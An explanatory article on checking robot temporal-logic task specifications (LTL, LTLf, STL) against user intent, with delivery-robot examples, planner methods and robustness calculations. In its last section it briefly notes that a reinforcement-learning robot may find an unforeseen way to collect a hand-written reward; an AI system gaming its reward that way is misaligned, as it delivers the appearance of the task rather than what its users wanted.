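# Whether a robot's formal task specification can be checked against what its user intended

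## Temporal-logic specifications and the gap between a formula and a wish

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Its best-known member, linear temporal logic (LTL), began in computer science as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and roboticists later adopted it for stating tasks. Someone writes the task as a formula, and a planner (the program that works out what the robot will do) searches for a plan that satisfies it. Such a planner can prove that its plan satisfies the formula, but not that the formula captures what the user wanted. Researchers disagree about how, and how fully, anyone can check whether it does.

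### States, traces and LTL

A formula is built from atomic propositions, basic statements about the robot or its surroundings that are each true or false at any given moment. A hospital delivery robot might have four: *lab*, *ward* and *corridor*, each true when the robot is in that place, and *cleaning*, true while someone is cleaning the corridor. Each proposition needs a grounding, a link to the sensor readings or map regions that make it true. A state lists the propositions that are true at one moment. For example, {corridor, cleaning} is the state in which the robot is in the corridor during cleaning, and { } is the state in which all four propositions are false. A trace is the sequence of states that one run of the robot produces, and a specification is a formula that divides all traces into allowed and forbidden ones.

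LTL traces never end. A robot that finishes its work and stands still produces a trace whose last state repeats for ever. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people understand LTL, tested their participants on traces of this form, with four states and a fifth that repeats. Here is one for the delivery robot:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, then for ever |
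|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | { } | {lab} | {corridor} | {ward} | {ward} |

Formulas join propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four temporal operators. The trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

| Operator | True at position *i* when | On the trace above |
|---|---|---|
| G φ, "always" | φ is true at *i* and at every later position | G ¬cleaning is true; G ward is false, because ward is false at position 0 |
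| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true at *i* or at some later position | F ward is true, thanks to position 3; F cleaning is false |
| X φ, "next" | φ is true at *i* + 1 | X lab is true; X ward is false |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to, but not including, *j* | ¬ward U lab is true with *j* = 1; lab U ward is false, because lab is already false at position 0 |

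Next and until would be enough on their own, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. The operators can also be nested. For example, F(lab ∧ F ward) is true if lab and F ward are both true at some position. Lab is true at position 1, and F ward is also true there because ward is true at position 3, so the formula is true.

The until operator is easy to get backwards in English, even for specialists. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, explain φ₁ U φ₂ in words as φ₁ holding at some future instant and φ₂ holding up to that point. Their formal clause, further down the same page, correctly puts φ₂ at the future instant. An appendix to *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also swaps φ₁ and φ₂ in this way.

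### Finite runs and measured time

LTLf is the version of LTL for finite traces, which suits most errands because they end. The syntax is the same, but "always" covers every state up to the last, and "eventually" must be satisfied by the last state. Formulas are often shorter as a result. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a philosopher who, if she wants ice cream, must eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) is enough. The LTL version needs an extra proposition for "melted" and two more clauses stating that the ice cream melts and then stays melted.

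The same formula can nevertheless change its meaning between the two logics. In LTL, G F ward requires the robot to come back to the ward again and again without end. De Giacomo and Vardi show that in LTLf it requires only that ward be true in the last state. The finite trace {lab}, {lab}, {lab}, {lab}, {ward} therefore satisfies G F ward, while {ward}, {lab}, {ward}, {lab}, {corridor}, with its two visits, violates it. Next has a trap of its own. At the last state there is no next state, so X φ is false there whatever φ is, and G(cleaning → X ¬corridor) fails on every finite trace that ends during cleaning, wherever the robot happens to be. (A second operator, weak next, is true at the last state and avoids this.)

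Neither logic can express "within 30 seconds" or "at least half a metre away", except by counting steps or defining a special proposition. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which can express both. An STL trace is a set of signals, which are numbers that vary over continuous time. The basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, and each temporal operator has a time interval, measured from the moment *t* at which it is evaluated. G<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ is true at *t* if φ is true at every moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*, and F<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ is true at *t* if φ is true at some moment in that window. φ U<sub>[a,b]</sub> ψ is true at *t* if ψ is true at some moment in the window and φ holds from *t* until then.

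Suppose the robot's distance *d* from the ward falls steadily and is 12, 9, 5, 2 and 0 metres at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. At time 0, F<sub>[0,30]</sub>(*d* < 1) is false because the distance never drops below 2 metres in the first 30 seconds, but F<sub>[0,40]</sub>(*d* < 1) and G<sub>[20,40]</sub>(*d* < 6) are true. If the robot's speed *v* never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, (*v* ≤ 0.5) U<sub>[0,40]</sub> (*d* < 1) is also true. STL also defines robustness, a number that measures how far a trace satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) a formula.

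The rule for "φ until ψ" varies between papers. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* (Maler and Ničković) requires φ to hold only strictly between time *t* and the moment ψ becomes true. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) requires φ at both ends too. The difference is harmless for most formulas, but it matters for "lab until corridor" when the lab and corridor do not overlap. No trace can satisfy that formula under Ye and Yin's rule, because the robot would have to be in both places at the instant of crossing, but a trace can satisfy it under Maler and Ničković's. Someone who checks a formula against a wish therefore has to know which semantics the planner uses, as well as the symbols.

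### A delivery and its two faults

A user gives the robot this task: "Collect the sample from the lab, bring it to the ward, and stay out of the corridor while it is being cleaned." A plausible formula is

F(lab ∧ F ward) ∧ G(cleaning → ¬corridor).

The first half requires the robot to visit the lab and then the ward. The second requires that it never be in the corridor while cleaning. The trace in the first table above satisfies both.

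The formula is too permissive because it would also allow the robot to drive into the lab, turn round, and arrive at the ward with an empty tray, which the user would reject. None of the four propositions concerns the sample, so rearranging the operators will not help. An engineer can add a proposition *delivered* and require F delivered, but the check then depends on how *delivered* is grounded. If it becomes true when the robot opens its tray in the ward, the robot can still satisfy the requirement with an empty tray.

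The second fault is that the formula is too strict. Consider { }, {lab}, {corridor}, {corridor, cleaning}, {ward, cleaning}, with the last state repeating. The robot is halfway along the corridor when a cleaner starts work there, and it drives on and delivers the sample. Most users would accept this. But the formula is false whatever the robot does next, because its "always" condition fails at position 3, where corridor and cleaning are both true. Since the robot does not control the cleaner, it can be sure of satisfying the formula only by avoiding the corridor altogether, unless it has some guarantee about when cleaning starts.

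One can try to repair the clause by restricting it to a robot that is outside when cleaning is under way:

G((cleaning ∧ ¬corridor) → X(cleaning → ¬corridor)).

A robot outside the corridor during cleaning must now stay outside for as long as the cleaning lasts, and a robot caught inside may leave. It may also park in front of the cleaner for an hour and leave then, which the original clause ruled out. A time limit seems the natural remedy. Maler and Ničković have a pattern for circuits in which a signal must settle within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay settled for at least 300. Transferred to the hospital, with ↑cleaning for the moment at which cleaning begins and times in seconds, it gives

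G(↑cleaning → F<sub>[0,30]</sub> G<sub>[0,600]</sub> ¬corridor),

so the robot must clear the corridor within 30 seconds and then keep out for ten minutes. If the cleaner finishes in two minutes, the clause is too strict; if the job takes twenty, it is too permissive. And the user never mentioned 30 seconds or ten minutes.

Order raises a similar difficulty. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) discusses a robot that has to visit a kitchen and then an office, for which an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office). That formula has the same shape as the first half of the delivery task, and it still allows the robot to enter the office before the kitchen, as long as it returns to the office later. The paper corrects this by adding ¬office U kitchen. The corresponding addition for the delivery, ¬ward U lab, would keep the robot out of the ward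 until it has been to the lab. A user worried about needless traffic through the ward might want that. But if the robot starts its shift in the ward, the added clause is false at position 0, and the robot cannot satisfy the specification whatever it does next.

### Two sets of traces

Each of these faults is a mismatch between two sets of traces. Let *S* be the set of traces that satisfy the formula, and let *I* be the user's intent, the set of traces the user would accept, whether or not the user has put it into words. The formula is too permissive if some trace is in *S* but not in *I* (*S* ∖ *I* ≠ ∅), too strict if some trace is in *I* but not in *S* (*I* ∖ *S* ≠ ∅), and exactly right if *S* = *I*. The delivery formula is both too permissive and too strict, so neither set contains the other, and the formula as a whole can't be described as simply too strong or too weak. The comparison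 works only if the traces record everything the user cares about, including where the sample is, even if the formula has no symbol for it.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a paper on turning informal program requirements into formulas, defines correctness in the same way. It calls a formula "sound" if it admits only intended behaviours and "complete" if it admits every intended behaviour. *SpecRL* (2026), on generating specifications for existing code, uses the two words almost the other way round. It calls a specification sound if it covers everything the program does and complete if it admits nothing more. The terms "too permissive" and "too strict" avoid this confusion.

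The two papers also compare specifications with different things. *SpecRL* uses an existing program, which a machine can run or reason about. In one of its examples, a method should return the largest number in an array, but the specification accepts any sufficiently large number. Software can detect that fault by comparing the specification with the code. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* compares a formula with the user's intent, and concludes that no automatic check of their equivalence is possible because only the user knows the intended set. *Intent Formalization* (2026), an article on specifying AI-written code, likewise finds no authority other than the user on whether a specification is correct.

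Treating intent as a set is an idealisation, though, because it assumes that for every trace there is a fact about whether the user would accept it. A user who has never imagined the robot and the cleaner meeting in the corridor may have no opinion until it happens or somebody asks.

The two kinds of error also receive unequal attention. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked people to judge STL specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. It counted a specification as valid if and only if at least one motion plan satisfied it and every such plan won the game, which means that *S* is non-empty and lies inside *I*. A specification that permitted one winning route and forbade all the others would pass. This is a sensible standard for safety, because a robot confined to acceptable behaviour does no harm by having few options. But it catches excessive strictness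 only when no plan satisfies the specification, and the user of a delivery robot with an over-strict specification will mostly notice that samples arrive late or not at all.

### Why a proof leaves the question open

Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system satisfies its specification, from validation, checking that the specification and the system built to it match what the user wants. Hurley and colleagues take the distinction from an IEEE software-engineering standard, under which validation means checking whether a product "solves the right problems". They note that usage varies between fields and that some people doubt the two are separate activities.

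Let *M* be the set of traces the robot can produce when running its plan. Verification establishes that *M* lies inside *S*, but the user needs *M* to lie inside *I*. The first guarantees the second only if *S* also lies inside *I*. More computing power or a more careful proof would not establish that, because the proof does not involve *I*. A proof that the delivery plan satisfies F(lab ∧ F ward) can therefore be correct even if the tray is empty.

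A faulty formula can also produce a good run if the robot's traces fall where *S* and *I* overlap. For example, the robot may have a separate routine that loads whatever is waiting at the lab hatch. One successful delivery is therefore weak evidence that the formula is correct, and the fault may stay hidden until someone changes the routine.

A formula matters more when planning software generates behaviour from it than when it only describes behaviour. Greenman and colleagues point out in *Little Tricky Logic* that a user who misunderstands a formula has no safeguard, because the tool will check or produce whatever behaviour the formula describes, wanted or not. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's claim that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than implementation errors. That is a judgement about software in general,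 and they give no figures for robots. If it holds even roughly for robots, most of the danger comes from the requirements, which verification assumes are correct.

### The wish, the words and the formula

Ye and Yin use separate notation for the user's intent, the sentence that expresses it, and the formula the planner receives. Menghi and colleagues distinguish the last two, calling the sentence a mission requirement, written in ordinary or near-ordinary language, and the formula a mission specification, written in logic. Meaning can be lost between the intent and the sentence or between the sentence and the formula, and the delivery example has a fault at each step.

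The empty tray results from an error in translating the user's words into the formula. The user said "bring it to the ward", where "it" was the sample, but whoever wrote the formula left the sample out. A careful comparison of the sentence with the formula would reveal the omission. The problem with the cleaner in the corridor comes from the user's wording. The user said "stay out of the corridor while it is being cleaned", and read literally, this forbids the robot from being in the corridor during cleaning, as the formula does. Those words did not match what the user wanted, so even a perfect translation would reproduce the problem.

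Ordinary requests can be ambiguous or incomplete. Menghi and colleagues give the example "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which may mean visiting the two rooms in any order or visiting the kitchen first. They collected 441 mission requirements, nearly all from development environments that practitioners use, and found most of them ambiguous. A reader may notice an ambiguity and ask about it, but omissions are harder to notice. Ye and Yin observe that people regularly leave out thresholds and triggering conditions, and expect the same people to correct the omission as soon as they see its consequences. If they are right, part of the user's intent becomes available only after someone has proposed a formula, and even the best reading of the original request would not capture all of it.

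### Four views on checking a formula

One way to check a formula against the user's wish is to read it. Each symbol has a fixed meaning, and many specifications fit into a few lines. This is roughly what researchers seem to mean when they call formal specifications interpretable, according to Siu and colleagues, who themselves doubt that it is enough. Other researchers would have a machine test the formula for contradictions and produce example behaviours for the user to accept or reject. Hurley and colleagues note that a single behaviour that satisfies the formula but violates the intent shows that the specification is invalid. In Ye and Yin's approach, the user never sees the notation. A language model translates the request into a formula and the formula back into ordinary language, and the user corrects the sentence until it matches the wish. A final view is that no notation, and no rendering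 of one, can settle whether the formula matches the intent, because the intent lies outside the notation and may not yet be complete in the user's own mind.

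## How a specification constrains a motion planner

A specification sorts traces into allowed and forbidden ones, but a planner must produce one particular motion. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) distinguishes three problems the planner may be solving. In the feasibility problem, any behaviour that satisfies the formula will do. In constrained optimisation, the planner looks for the satisfying behaviour that is best by some measure, such as speed. In optimal satisfaction, it looks for the behaviour that satisfies the formula to the highest degree, and may return one that violates it slightly if nothing better exists. Planners for LTL mostly search graphs, while planners for STL mostly solve numerical optimisation problems.

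### From regions to a path

The LTL approach first divides the workspace into regions within which no location proposition changes truth value. Suppose the delivery robot's map has four such regions in a row: a charging dock, where no proposition is true, then the lab, the corridor and the ward. The planner stores the regions, their labels and the moves between neighbours as a graph called a transition system. Staying put also counts as a move.

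A program then translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads a trace one state at a time and keeps track of progress. F(lab ∧ F ward) needs three automaton states:

- q₀, the start. The robot has not been in the lab yet. The automaton stays here until it reads a state containing *lab*, and then moves to q₁.
- q₁. The robot has been in the lab but has not reached the ward since. The automaton stays here until it reads *ward*, and then moves to q₂.
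- q₂, the accepting state. The automaton stays here whatever it reads.

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it is in an accepting state infinitely often. For this task, one arrival at q₂ is enough, because the automaton never leaves it. For G F *ward*, the automaton leaves its accepting state whenever it reads a state without *ward*, so it must return each time. LTLf needs only a finite automaton, which accepts if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

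The planner next combines the map with the automaton. A pair such as (corridor, q₁) records where the robot is and how much of the task it has done. Four regions and three automaton states give twelve pairs, and the planner links two pairs if the robot can make the move and the automaton can make the matching transition. The result is the product automaton. In Tumova and colleagues' version, the automaton reads the label of the region from which the robot is moving, so the delivery runs

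(dock, q₀) → (lab, q₀) → (corridor, q₁) → (ward, q₁) → (ward, q₂),

and then repeats the last pair for ever.

The planner finds such a run with an ordinary graph search for a "lasso", a finite path that leads into a cycle containing an accepting state. *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2010) states that removing the automaton states from any accepting run of the product leaves a run of the transition system that satisfies the formula. Conversely, as Tumova and colleagues point out, if the product contains no lasso, no plan on that map satisfies the formula.

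To follow the sequence dock, lab, corridor, ward, the robot needs a controller for each region that drives it into the next region without entering any other. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, built such a chain of controllers and guaranteed that the continuous motion satisfies the formula if the discrete plan does. Their robot could reach any commanded velocity instantly. A robot with appreciable mass overshoots, so Fainekos, Girard and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal logic motion planning for dynamic robots*, planned for a simplified robot and set a bound, δ, on how far the real one can deviate from it. They shrank by δ every region the robot must visit and enlarged by δ every region it must avoid. A plan that satisfies the formula on the altered map satisfies it on the original map even if the robot is off course by the full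 δ.

For the controller in that paper, δ is twice the simplified robot's top speed, so a robot limited to 0.25 metres per second needs a margin of half a metre. But if the obstacles on both sides of a one-metre gap each grow by half a metre, the gap disappears from the map, and the planner will reject a route that the robot could perhaps have taken.

### Planning against the environment

So far, only the robot's own actions have changed anything. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, identify this as the standard assumption of classical planning. The other half of the delivery formula, G(cleaning → ¬corridor), does not fit this assumption, because the cleaner decides when *cleaning* is true. A fixed route cannot respond to that, so the robot needs a strategy that depends on what it senses.

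Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, compute such a strategy by treating the task as a game between the robot and its environment. The environment controls the sensor propositions, such as *cleaning*, and the robot controls its location and actions. At each step the environment moves first, and the robot senses the result before choosing its move. The specification has the form φₑ → φₛ, where φₑ contains assumptions about the environment and φₛ contains requirements on the robot. Each side consists of starting conditions, rules about what may follow what, and goals that must come true again and again. If the robot can win whatever the environment does within the assumptions, the algorithm extracts a winning strategy as an automaton. Otherwise the specification is unrealizable and the user gets no controller.

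Their running example is a robot that looks for Nemo in four of twelve regions. When it finds him, it turns on its camera and stays where it is. If he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search. No fixed route is correct, because the right motion depends on where Nemo turns up.

The delivery robot needs a guarantee about when cleaning starts, and in the game this becomes an explicit assumption. Let the corridor now take up three cells of the map, so that a robot in the middle cell cannot get out in a single step. With the corridor as the only route to the ward, the task is unrealizable as it stands. Two assumptions make it realizable:

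G((corridor ∧ ¬cleaning) → X ¬cleaning), that cleaning never starts while the robot is in the corridor, and

G F ¬cleaning, that the corridor is free again and again.

The robot can now wait beside the corridor until it is free and then cross. (The goal F(lab ∧ F ward) is not of the again-and-again kind, but an extra proposition that becomes true when the errand is complete, and stays true, solves that.)

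If the map treats the corridor as one cell, the assumption about when cleaning starts seems unnecessary. The robot moves after the environment in each step, so in the model it can leave the corridor in the same step that cleaning begins. A real robot would need several seconds to leave, and the cleaner would be in the corridor during that time. The choice of map therefore changes whether the task is judged possible.

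Assumptions also weaken the result. An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so if the environment breaks φₑ, any robot behaviour satisfies the specification. If Nemo appears in a region where the assumptions say he cannot be seen, the automaton has no transition to follow and execution stops. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also note that the environment may fail to reach its goals because the robot prevented it. Suppose an engineer adds the harmless-looking assumption G F cleaning, that the cleaner keeps coming back. If the robot parks permanently in the corridor, cleaning can never start, so the assumption is false and the whole specification is true even though the sample never leaves the lab.

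### Robustness

With STL, a planner can also ask by how much a trace satisfies a formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, replaced the values true and false with a real number, the robustness ρ. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed a similar measure for metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time intervals. The definition follows the structure of the formula. Write each basic statement as μ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. Then, at time *t*:

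| Formula | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x(*t*)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, *t*) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, *t*) and ρ(ψ, *t*) |
| G<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
| F<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
| φ U<sub>[a,b]</sub> ψ | the maximum, over *t*″ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, *t*″) and the minimum of ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t* to *t*″ |

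"Always" takes a minimum because a single violation breaks it, and "eventually" takes a maximum because it needs to hold at only one moment. A result of exactly zero is a borderline case. The endpoint again matters for "until". In Tumova and colleagues' survey, the source of this definition, the robustness rule includes φ at the moment *t*″, but the true-or-false rule stops just before it.

Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from an obstacle and eventually come within 0.5 metres of a goal. The planner predicts four readings of each distance:

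| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | |
| Distance minus 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | minimum: 0.2 |
| Distance to goal | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| 0.5 minus distance | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | maximum: 0.4 |

The conjunction has robustness 0.2, the smaller of the two results. The formula therefore stays true as long as the error in each reading is less than 0.2 metres. The obstacle reading at step 2 alone determines this value, and the other readings could get somewhat worse without changing it.

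Robustness also depends on choices that don't affect which traces the formula allows, such as the unit of measurement. A second trajectory, with obstacle distances 2.5, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.6 and goal distances 3, 2.2, 1.1 and 0.4, keeps further from the obstacle than the original but only just reaches the goal. Its two results are 0.5 and 0.1, so its robustness is 0.1, and a planner that maximises robustness will choose the original, whose robustness is 0.2. If the engineer instead measures the goal distance and its threshold in centimetres, the goal results become 40 for the original and 10 for the second trajectory. The obstacle results are now the smaller ones, so robustness is 0.2 for the original and 0.5 for the second, and the planner chooses the second. Both trajectories satisfy the formula in either unit, but changing the unit changes the path the robot takes.

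### Optimising robustness

To find a trajectory with high robustness, a planner has to search through minima and maxima, which have sharp corners and many local peaks. One approach turns them into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the "big-M" encoding, Tumova and colleagues refer to work by Raman and colleagues from 2014. To encode "eventually", the program introduces for each time step a variable δₜ that is either 0 or 1, picks a very large constant *M*, and requires

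ρ ≥ μₜ for every *t*, ρ ≤ μₜ + *M*(1 − δₜ) for every *t*, and Σ δₜ ≥ 1.

In the example, μₜ takes the values −2.5, −1.5, −0.4 and 0.4, so under the left-hand condition ρ must be at least 0.4. At least one δₜ must be 1, and at that step the *M* term is zero, so ρ can be at most μₜ. Only step 3 meets both conditions, so ρ must be exactly 0.4, and δ in effect marks the step at which the robot fulfils "eventually".

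If the robot's dynamics and all the constraints are linear or convex, solvers can find the best trajectory and prove that it is the best. The difficulty is the number of 0–1 variables, which grows with the complexity of the formula, the length of the trajectory and the number of time steps per second. A single "eventually" over 40 seconds needs about 400 of these variables at ten steps a second.

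Gradient methods avoid these variables by smoothing the corners. One smooth substitute for the maximum is the weighted average

Σ μₜ exp(ημₜ) / Σ exp(ημₜ),

in which larger values get larger weights, and increasingly so as η grows. For the goal readings above, η = 10 gives 0.3997, very close to the true 0.4. But η = 1 gives −0.09, so a trajectory that reaches the goal appears to miss it. The error is always on this side, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, and a positive value can therefore be trusted. The method copes with many dimensions and with complicated dynamics, but it climbs to the nearest peak, which may be a low one, and Tumova and colleagues warn that it often needs a starting trajectory that already satisfies the formula.

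Either method can run in a receding horizon, where the robot plans some distance ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, measures where it is and plans again. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems* uses the same idea for discrete planners, to keep the computation manageable. With STL, the planner has to account for the time already elapsed. If the robot must reach the goal within 40 seconds, the plan it makes after 10 seconds must get it there within 30. A planner that restarted the 40-second limit at every step could keep postponing the arrival, and the robot might never reach the goal.

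Other methods enforce the formula in the feedback controller itself. A control barrier function *h* is positive where the robot is safe, and the controller limits how fast *h* may fall as it nears zero. For "always at least 1 metre from the obstacle", *h* is the distance minus 1. If *h* may fall by at most half its value per second, a robot at 1.2 metres may approach at no more than 0.1 metres per second, and a robot at exactly 1 metre may not approach at all. Related functions draw the robot towards a goal and so implement "eventually". These controllers react quickly, but they handle only part of STL, and "or" is particularly hard to handle.

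### What planners can handle in 2026

The size of the problem is still the main obstacle. An LTL automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula, although in practice it is usually much smaller than that. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, cite a task of collecting five keys and opening five doors, for which a laptop took about half an hour to build an automaton with 65 nodes and 792 edges. Reactive synthesis for full LTL is doubly exponential. Kress-Gazit and colleagues restricted the form of the formulas to get an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. In 2009, their desktop computer took about an hour for an automaton with 50,000 states.

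Later work mostly gets round these limits by breaking up the problem. Luo and Liu split a large LTLf specification into a hierarchy of small ones and planned complex tasks for up to 30 robots in about three minutes. Their program could not build the automaton for the undivided version within an hour. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning with Convex Optimization via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Kurtz and Lin, 2023) combines the product automaton with convex optimisation, so that one calculation chooses both the sequence of regions and the path through them. Tumova and colleagues describe work from 2025 that uses STL to guide the steps of a two-legged robot so that it recovers from pushes. They add that many current systems use an automaton for the long-range plan and optimisation or feedback control beneath it.

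The methods differ in what a failure to find a plan tells the user:

| Method | If it returns a plan | If it returns none |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton and graph search | The plan satisfies the formula on the map | No plan on that map does |
| Sampling-based search, which tries out random positions | The path satisfies the formula on the map | A longer search might find one |
| Mixed-integer programming, linear or convex model | The trajectory satisfies the formula at the sampled times | No trajectory in the model does |
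| Gradient methods | The trajectory satisfies the formula at the sampled times | Nothing follows; the search may have stuck at a low peak |

Both mixed-integer and gradient methods can also return a trajectory with negative robustness if they are set to maximise robustness rather than to keep it above zero. Suppose the best achievable value in the obstacle example is −0.3. The robot may then miss the goal region by 0.3 metres, intrude on its safety distance by 0.3 metres, or both. The minimum is −0.3 in all three cases, although the difference may matter to people nearby.

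### What a successful plan proves

When a planner treats the formula as a hard requirement and finds a plan, that plan provably satisfies the formula in the model used. For a reactive strategy, this holds for every behaviour of the environment that respects the assumptions. The proof does not cover anything outside the model, including errors in the map or the sensors.

Even the meaning of "always" depends on the model. A planner that works with four readings checks the formula only at those four moments. Between steps 2 and 3 of the example, the robot could come within 0.9 metres of the obstacle and be back at 1.6 metres by the next reading, and the formula would still count as true. The model must also include an assumption about what happens after the plan ends. Bauer and Haslum explain that planners often evaluate a finite plan as if its last state repeated for ever. A delivery that ends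 with the robot parked in the ward then satisfies G(cleaning → ¬corridor). They also describe a stricter rule, which accepts a plan only if the formula will be true whatever happens afterwards. No finite plan could satisfy the clause under that rule, since someone might later send the robot through the corridor during cleaning.

Physical disturbances must be modelled separately. For an underwater vehicle in a current, the guarantee takes the form "for every disturbance within this bound, the vehicle satisfies the formula". If the bound is too large, there may be no plan that meets the guarantee, and if it is too small, the vehicle may fail in the water despite the proof. Verhagen and colleagues, in 2024 work summarised in the survey by Tumova and colleagues, computed the largest disturbance under which the vehicle could still satisfy its specification. An operator can compare that limit with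 the day's conditions before launching. In another of the survey's examples, robots moved free-floating objects by bumping into them on a laboratory platform that imitates weightlessness. Because the collision model was simplified and the plan did not account for disturbances, the robots had to replan during the run to satisfy the formula.

### What the cost function decides

Many motions usually satisfy the same formula, so the planner has to choose among them. In an example from Kurtz and Lin, a robot must reach region *a* or region *b*, and it goes to *b* because that path is shorter. Nothing in the formula favours *b*, and with a different starting point or cost function the robot could go to *a*. In reactive synthesis, the algorithm makes this choice when it extracts a strategy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues extract the strategy that reaches its goals in the fewest transitions, but they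 mention that one could instead permit every route that eventually completes the task.

The planner's choice is harmless as long as the user would accept all the candidates. But if the formula omits something the user wants, the planner is likely to leave it out whenever including it would worsen the planner's objective. Suppose the drive from the dock through the lab to the ward takes 60 seconds and loading the sample takes another 20. Both the 60-second run and the 80-second run satisfy F(lab ∧ F ward), so a planner that minimises time always returns the 60-second run, and the robot arrives with an empty tray. Minimising energy would probably not help, because loading uses energy too. A planner that maximises robustness, with "in the lab" measured as distance from the lab's edge, would send the robot deep into the room, but the robot would still leave without the sample.

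A person given the same instruction would fill the gap with common sense, but the planner has only the formula and the cost function. An omission from the formula therefore carries over into the robot's behaviour, and does so more reliably when the planner optimises better. A suboptimal planner might have stayed at the hatch long enough for someone to load the tray.

If a formula is too strict, the cost function has too little influence, because a hard requirement takes precedence over any saving. If the formula forbids the corridor during cleaning, the robot will take a ten-minute detour through the basement to avoid two seconds of overlap with a cleaner who is packing up. The planner cannot trade off the two seconds against the ten minutes unless someone moves the clause from the requirements into the cost function and decides how heavily to penalize each second in the corridor.

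A cost function can also hide a fault in the formula, much as a separate loading routine can. If the planner penalises narrow gaps, the robot will keep its distance from beds that the formula omits, until an engineer lowers the penalty to save time. In their experiment, Siu and colleagues required every plan that satisfies the specification to be acceptable. This standard guards against such hidden faults because it does not depend on which plan the software chooses. It also makes checking much harder, because the person must consider all the traces the formula allows rather than the one on the screen.

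## The case for reading the formula directly

A fault in a formula can stay hidden as long as the planner happens to choose good plans. A person reading the formula can still find the fault, because the formula alone determines which traces it allows. Many researchers in robotics and AI planning consider being able to inspect a specification this way one of the main attractions of temporal logic.

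### What the symbols give a reader

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, take as a premise that LTL is easier to interpret than automata or other formal languages. They point out that, like ordinary language, it is declarative (a formula gives the condition to meet, not the steps for meeting it) and compositional (the meaning of a large formula follows from the meanings of its parts). With English words in place of the operators, G *have-key* becomes "always have-key". *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a project page from Penn ASSET at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)". A cook with no training in logic could probably find a problem with that, such as that it allows the robot to leave the pasta boiling for another hour once it is cooked.

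The delivery formula, F(lab ∧ F ward) ∧ G(cleaning → ¬corridor), shows roughly how far such reading can go. A reader can find the empty-tray fault by going through the formula's list of propositions, without imagining any traces. The middle ∧ requires a trace to satisfy both halves, so the formula is too strict if either half forbids something the user would accept. A reader can therefore check for excessive strictness one clause at a time. Excessive permissiveness is harder to find this way, because an unwanted trace gets through only if every clause allows it, and the reader has to keep all of them in mind.

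A robot controlled by a neural network has no comparable formula to read. Its behaviour depends on a large number of parameters, most of which have no stated meaning. This contrast still motivates research, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes recent attempts to use formal methods to address the weaknesses of purely learned behaviour.

Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers usually write the reward by hand, and the robot may find an unforeseen way to collect it. Li and colleagues instead computed the reward from a formula in a language they call "very similar to plain English", and they argue that people can more easily align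 a reward with their intentions if they can read it. Two robots learned in simulation to cook and serve hot dogs and then did so on real hardware. Because the formula divides the task into stages, the researchers could test the learned behaviour stage by stage. One arm was slow to learn to switch on the grill, and the reward showed why, since the arm received none until the switch flipped.

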